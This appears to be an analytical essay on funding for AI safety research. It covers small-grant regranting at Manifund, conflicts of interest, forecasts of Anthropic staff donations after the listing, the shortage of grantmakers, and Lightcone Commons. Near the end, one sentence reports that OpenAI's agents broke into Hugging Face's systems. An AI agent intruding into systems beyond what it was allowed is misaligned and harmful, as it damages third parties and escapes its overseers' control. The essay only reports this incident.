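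Chen replied to the post by comparing small grants to early investments in start-ups, where one huge success can make up for many failures. He imagined funding 100 projects. If one is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest are worth about nothing, funding them all yields +600, and a cautious funder who misses the best one does worse. If instead two are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, funding them all loses 1,000, and careful checks matter a lot. Chen guessed that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm.

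This addresses the worry about harmful projects better than the worry about rejects. If other funders have already funded the best project in the first example, a regrantor who funds all the rest pays for four harmful projects and gets no great success.

The subject came up again in June 2025, in the comments on *Announcing Manival* (Nottingham, 2025), which introduced an AI tool for scoring grant proposals. Trevor Levin of Open Philanthropy asked how the tool would deal with adverse selection. Chen answered that a grantmaker could set it to look for warning signs, such as a large funder that had stopped supporting a project. But he thought, without much confidence, that the losses from adverse selection were "pretty negligible" compared with the gains from growing the field, and that a shortage of great projects was a bigger problem.

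Levin agreed that other problems were bigger, but thought this one still deserved attention. He worried more when the planned donation was large, the recipient had been around for a while, or the project was risky. Big funders are more likely to have missed small grants, and funding one person is usually less risky than helping them run an organisation. Levin urged people giving six figures or more to check with professional grantmakers first.

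The two men disagree less than it seems. Levin's warning signs overlap with the features Chen had found in Richardson's poor fits, which were large grants to established recipients. A $5,000 grant to an unknown researcher avoids most of the danger because no large funder has considered it. For larger grants, calling the funders who said no would take little effort and reduce the risk. Manifund's public comments can't replace that call, since few people will write openly that they rejected someone for dishonesty.

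### Favouritism and conflicts of interest

Young's second-hand stories of favouritism come from the Future Fund, which kept its regrantors secret. Manifund names its regrantors, which gives strangers a fairer chance to ask them for money. But everyone also knows whom to impress, which could make favouritism worse.

Publication encourages people to declare their interests. When Thomas Larsen and Lauren Mangla gave to Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, Larsen included a note on conflicts of interest and Mangla mentioned that her employer was working with Lightcone. Kidd once funded only part of a project to assess the results of AI safety work because he ran or advised several of the organisations involved. Outsiders can weigh these ties, but they can't see which proposals a regrantor ignored.

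Grantmakers can also learn useful things through the ties that create conflicts. Hubinger knew that Hoogland was promising because he had mentored Hoogland. Weinberg, who offered the matching money, is Chen's wife, and her $50,000 budget drew complaints in 2023. She agreed then that she wasn't qualified to be a grantmaker in the usual sense. Her early support for Timaeus counts in her favour, but it is little evidence of skill because it was a single good choice that several other people also made.

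The programme may become more insular as it grows. Several of the 2025 regrantors had received Manifund grants themselves, and Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026) names five more past grantees. Manifund sees this as a strength, because people who have done good work gain influence over who gets funded next. But it could equally lead to a group of friends funding one another, even if they all explain their grants honestly in public.

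Young wants stricter reporting of conflicts of interest, including prediction markets on whether grant evaluators will fail to declare an important conflict. Chen has proposed an "AI safety court" that would hear allegations within the community and publish its reasoning. He still thinks the major mistakes of the Future Fund era were "errors of omission", which suggests that he worries more about good projects going unfunded than about money going to the wrong people.

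## Chen's forecast of new donors and the shortage of grantmakers

Chen expects far more money to reach AI safety than the field has ever had. He has forecast that gifts from the staff of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, would feel like "10 new OpenPhils", using the old nickname for Coefficient Giving.

In a 2025 talk at The Curve, an AI conference, Chen estimated yearly spending at hundreds of billions of dollars on AI and $100 million to $500 million on AI safety. For comparison, he said non-profits spend about $10 billion a year on climate change. He expected safety's share of AI spending to rise as more people noticed the risks, but thought the safety budget would grow even if its share stayed the same, because AI spending was growing so quickly.

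Chen doubted that the existing grant system could handle the money from new donors. He complained that funders pay what a project costs rather than what it is worth, attach restrictions, and take a long time. He also described "funder chicken", in which funders wait for one another to fund a project, as he remembered regrantors doing with Timaeus.

### The arithmetic behind "10 new OpenPhils"

Writing on the Effective Altruism Forum as Austin, Chen started from Anthropic's valuation at the time, $350 billion, and guessed that its roughly 3,000 employees held 6% of the company:

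6% × $350bn = $21bn

$21bn ÷ 3,000 ≈ $7m each

Equity varies widely around the average, since early employees have far more than new hires. Chen thought 6% was somewhat conservative and wouldn't have been surprised by 12% to 20%.

Yarrow Bouchard, another forum user, couldn't see how the $21 billion in equity would amount to ten Open Philanthropies. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, was worth about $12 billion and had pledged to give away at least half, or $6 billion. The full $21 billion is only 3.5 times that. If people sympathetic to effective altruism held half of the equity and gave half of their share to the movement's causes, they would give about $5 billion, or roughly one Open Philanthropy.

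Chen replied that he had meant the phrase to convey "a gestalt or a vibe", not a careful estimate. He added that the total could be higher because employees might own 15% of the company, the stock might rise, and Anthropic was matching some donations three to one. On Bouchard's assumptions, a 15% stake would yield about $13 billion, and a three-to-one match on all of it would bring the total to $52.5 billion, nearly nine times Moskovitz's $6 billion. So Chen's number was reachable only if employees owned much more than he had first assumed and every donor got the most generous match.

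He offered an even-odds bet that yearly giving in effective altruism would exceed $10 billion, about ten times the record, by the end of 2031. Bouchard thought 2031 was too far away to be interesting and proposed a bet on the end of 2026 instead.

### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. In *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Canelakes (2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. TechCrunch estimated that they had pledged stock worth $23 billion, and that the company's match would add roughly $53 billion.

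Bouchard's assumptions have held up surprisingly well. A 6% stake in a $1.5 trillion company is worth $90 billion, and half of half of that is $22.5 billion, almost exactly what employees have pledged. But Bouchard's conclusion no longer holds, because the company is worth over four times as much and the match more than triples the pledges. The pledges and match total $76 billion, over twelve times the $6 billion Bouchard used for Open Philanthropy.

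Chen's phrase now looks about right as a measure of money promised to charity, but it is a poor guide to AI safety funding. The pledges cover charity in general, and nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety. The total also moves with the share price. By 23 November the stock had fallen to $87.64, from the roughly $95 that TechCrunch used, which cut the value of the pledges and match by about $6 billion.

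Anthropic has also put shares worth about $74 billion into a fund of its own, but hasn't said when the fund will start giving. The co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity was worth $112 billion at the listing price, but the company's filing describes these pledges as revocable, and the founders haven't settled on recipients.

Very little of this money has moved. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, as the Associated Press reported, and the founders may have to wait until November. Shares can then sit in donor-advised funds for years, because the law doesn't require those funds to pay out.

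The gifts Anthropic has announced so far come from the company rather than its staff, and none offered a grant that an independent researcher looking for $5,000 could apply for. They include $200 million for work on AI and jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people at non-profits, and $50 million for non-profits in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the first recipients included a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme. The closest to AI safety is $40 million for Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

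### Whether many donors will mean many small grants

For independent researchers, the most important part of Chen's reply to Bouchard was his guess that hundreds or thousands of Anthropic donors would make more and smaller grants than Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy made relatively few, very large grants on behalf of one donor, Moskovitz.

New donors will give researchers many more independent funders only if those donors choose grants for themselves. In a recorded conversation with Oliver Habryka that he published in 2026, Chen said that Anthropic employees who already had cash seemed to be planning to give most of it through Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Chen found this confusing. Habryka asked what else they were supposed to do, since they have jobs and no time to judge proposals. But if a thousand donors all rely on the same adviser, researchers gain only one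 more large funder. Habryka also thinks Longview has mostly recommended projects that look respectable to outsiders.

Habryka's criticism deserves some skepticism because he was about to launch a competing service. The same applies to Chen. Still, Chen's remark about Longview is more believable because it counts against his own forecast.

### How money can pile up while researchers go without

Julian Hazell, who spent two and a half years making AI policy grants at Coefficient Giving, estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. He called this a low-confidence guess that took him 20 minutes. His estimate was 70 to 90 when he included managers and people in neighbouring roles.

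The sums grantmakers handle are growing much faster than their number. According to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, Coefficient Giving spent over $400 million on AI safety in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. By Hazell's rough count, Coefficient Giving's staff working on catastrophic risks only doubled or slightly more than doubled between 2022 and 2025.

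Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in their first year. Over 250 working days, that is $120,000 a day. Suppose this person spends a day checking a request for $5,000. That delays $120,000 in other grants, so the small project would need to do 24 times as much good per dollar as they would to justify the delay. If the check takes only an hour, the project would need to do three times as much.

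A grantmaker in this position can reasonably ignore an excellent small project. If the budget doubles and the staff doesn't, staff have to allocate twice as much money per hour, and a small project has to be twice as good to justify the time spent on it. More money can therefore leave independent researchers no better off, or even make a large funder less likely to read their applications. This supports Chen's case for light checks on small grants, and for handing them to people with small budgets, since $5,000 is a significant amount to a regrantor with $100,000.

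Hazell's experience suggests that the problem is real. He regularly saw plausibly good enough proposals get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them. Coefficient Giving also paused its open call for AI policy work, partly so that its staff had time to seek out founders and suggest projects to them. That may well be a better use of their time, but it makes it harder for people the staff don't know to propose a project.

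Both sources have reasons to stress the shortage. Hazell was trying to persuade people to become grantmakers, and 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and used to employ the guide's author. But a funder gains little from admitting that it turns down good work for lack of time.

Hiring more people is difficult. Hazell said Coefficient Giving easily attracts bright young applicants but lacks experienced people who can manage them and set a direction. Checking a grantmaker's judgement takes almost as long as making the decision again, unlike reviewing a researcher's paper before publication. Hazell also thought the organisation had probably just hired too slowly at times.

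### Whether good projects are scarce

Manifund describes a different bottleneck in its 2026 fundraising appeal. It says everyone expects a lot of money from Anthropic and OpenAI, "but there's a lack of good opportunities". Chen similarly told Habryka that when young people ask him how to help distribute the coming money, he advises many of them to start a project instead, because he expects organisations, people and good ideas to be scarcer than funds.

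This can be true even though it seems to conflict with the complaint that good researchers can't get small grants, because "opportunity" means something different to a donor with $50 million. That donor needs organisations that can spend millions well, and there aren't many. The Astralis Foundation, which Hazell was about to join, set aside around $10 million for a 2026 call on the role of medium-sized countries, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. At those sizes it can fund at most about a hundred projects, and probably far fewer. Somebody who wants $5,000 to run experiments isn't competing for the same money and doesn't relieve large donors' shortage of opportunities, at least not this year.

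Small grants may later relieve the shortage of people if some recipients go on to found organisations. Manifund makes this argument for regranting, and its favourite example is Timaeus. Slow decisions can also make the shortage worse. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving described two researchers who left a major AI company and started a new organisation with Coefficient's money. Both had other offers, and Brewer thought the grant probably wouldn't have happened if Coefficient had moved more slowly. The two were well connected, so a newcomer can't expect the same attention. Still, the case supports Chen's view of speed, and it comes from the funder he used to criticise.

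Some researchers go unfunded because their proposals are weak. Hazell's recollection shows that this isn't true of all of them, but nobody has counted how many good small proposals go unfunded.

Thirteen Manifund regrantors gave away about $2 million in 2025, and Manifund wants at least that much again. Its more ambitious target is $5 million, with $200,000 each for 15 proven regrantors, $50,000 each for 20 others, and the remaining $1 million for people who are spending well. That $5 million is half a percent of what Coefficient Giving plans to spend on AI safety in 2026, but it would pay for about 325 grants at the average size of Manifund's past regrants. Small grants could therefore reach many more people at little cost to the new donors.

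### The quick programmes of 2026

In 2026, Chen advertised other people's fast grants. Leo Gao, a researcher with money to give, started one of these programmes. He asked Chen for help with the logistics of "microgranting", sent him a document to review, and launched the same day. Gao wanted unusual, ambitious ideas and was tired of the way academics write proposals. By the time Chen advertised the programme, Gao had made ten grants of $10,000, mostly for technical safety work.

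Manifund treats this as a trial run for a wider scheme in which AI company employees fund part of their own regranting budgets and Manifund handles the payments. Chen predicted to Bouchard that donors from the industry would make small grants directly, and this is the clearest case so far, though it involves only one donor and $100,000.

Matt Brooks, Anton Makiievskyi and Melissa Samworth organised a public $1 million round aimed at the smaller grants that existing funders neglect. They also wanted to build a public list of AI safety projects seeking money, with references and track records. Their first reviewers were Ryan Kidd, Gavin Leech and Marcus Abramovitch, all Manifund regrantors. Choosing regrantors probably made the round quicker to set up, but it also means that a researcher Kidd has already turned down may have him as a reviewer again when applying to another funder.

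Chen recommended two more funders for their speed, even though they compete with Manifund: Rapid Grants from BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), run by Jueyan Zhang.

Chen's own new project, Surplus, is an incubator that gives young software companies three months of money, advice and office space. He had raised $1.5 million for it. Chen prefers companies for this project because paying customers tell them whether they are useful, and because newly rich non-profits will need to buy tools and services. When Habryka asked how projects that inform the public would earn anything, Chen agreed that these would have the most trouble making money. Most independent safety research has the same problem, so Surplus does little for the people Chen usually writes about.

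### Lightcone Commons

Habryka's response to the expected money is Lightcone Commons, the shared platform that took over most of the LTFF's applications. In *Lightcone Commons*, he expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, offered $10 million if others matched it, and Moskovitz offered about $5 million. The LTFF and the ARM Fund offered about $2 million each, and two anonymous donors offered at least $5 million between them.

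Each funder ranks projects, or evaluators whose judgement they trust, and says how much each should get before money goes to the next. When several funders want the same project, the software splits the cost in proportion to their budgets. If a funder giving $2 million and another giving $1 million both want a project to have $90,000, they pay $60,000 and $30,000. Neither gains much by waiting for the other, so this directly remedies funder chicken. Funders also see where their money would go before they commit any.

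The form has only four required parts. Habryka also imported recent applications from Manifund, so some researchers entered the round without filling out the form. Lightcone Commons has since decided the first round's grants.

However, the fees favour large grants. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, so they earn $100 from a $5,000 grant and $10,000 from a $500,000 grant, though the larger one rarely takes a hundred times as long to judge. This gives them the same reason to skip small requests that a full-time grantmaker has. They may also care about more than the fee, and several in the first round were well known for other work.

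Direct grantors, who have budgets for urgent cases, get their money back if the next round also funds the projects they chose. If a grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 awarded to that project in the next round goes back to the grantor. A grantor who picks well can therefore reuse the same money every three months, whereas a Manifund regrantor needs a donor to refill the budget.

### Where Chen and Habryka differ

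Chen and Habryka recorded their conversation before either of their projects had launched. An AI edited the transcript for readability, and Chen warns that the edited version sometimes distorts what the speakers meant.

Chen and Habryka both dislike the Survival and Flourishing Fund's application form, which Chen called the most complicated he had ever seen, and neither understands why the fund wants every recommender to read every application. Chen was more positive about the fund overall, praising it for letting recipients spend their grants as they see fit and for its relatively quick speculation grants. Habryka said the fund had just stopped making these grants to advocacy groups, leaving about 25 organisations without money they had been counting on.

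Chen and Habryka differ mainly over whose problem to solve. Chen usually starts with applicants, who need a fast answer and an easy form. Habryka had already run Lightspeed Grants, a round designed around applicants, and said that this was no longer his priority. He now wanted to make giving easy for rich people who don't know whom to trust, because otherwise their money may never reach a charity. Given how much Anthropic stock is waiting to be donated, he may be right that the donors' problem is bigger. But a platform that satisfies its funders can still take five months to answer applicants.

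Habryka also doubts that grantmaking should be a full-time profession. He thinks people who only give money away lose touch with the work they are judging. Chen pointed out that this was a criticism of Coefficient Giving's whole model, but didn't say whether he shared it. Manifund's use of part-time regrantors fits Habryka's view fairly well. Hazell and 80,000 Hours want many more professional grantmakers. At the current rate of hiring, the new donors will probably need both professionals and part-time regrantors.

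### If AI companies lose their value

Most of the expected money depends on how much AI companies are worth. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely they are to crash, meaning a drop of about 80% in the leading companies' valuations or revenue within two years. He wrote the questions in October for a strategy meeting and published them on 26 November with comments from about five people. Nobody gave a calculation, but one commenter reported that Claude put the chance at 10% and said their own guess would have been higher.

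After an 80% fall, the employees' pledges and Anthropic's match would be worth about $14 billion, still more than twice Bouchard's figure for Open Philanthropy. But the older funders could have less to give at the same time. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily invested in AI too. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and he and his wife, Cari Tuna, have moved that stake into a non-profit. They can no longer profit from it personally, but its value still depends on Anthropic's. Tallinn and Moskovitz together offered about $15 million of the roughly $24 million on Lightcone Commons' first list of funders. Tallinn's share also depended on what others gave, so if another donor had lost money and given less, Tallinn might have given less too.

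On the related question of independence, Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help investigate. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

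One of Chen's commenters thought a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI progress had slowed. But Chen's reply to another comment suggests that a crash could also happen because the government shut Anthropic down in favour of a rival's chatbot. AI would then be as dangerous as before, with much less money to study it. Anthropic's staff could protect their gifts by selling shares early and holding cash, but many can't sell much before spring.
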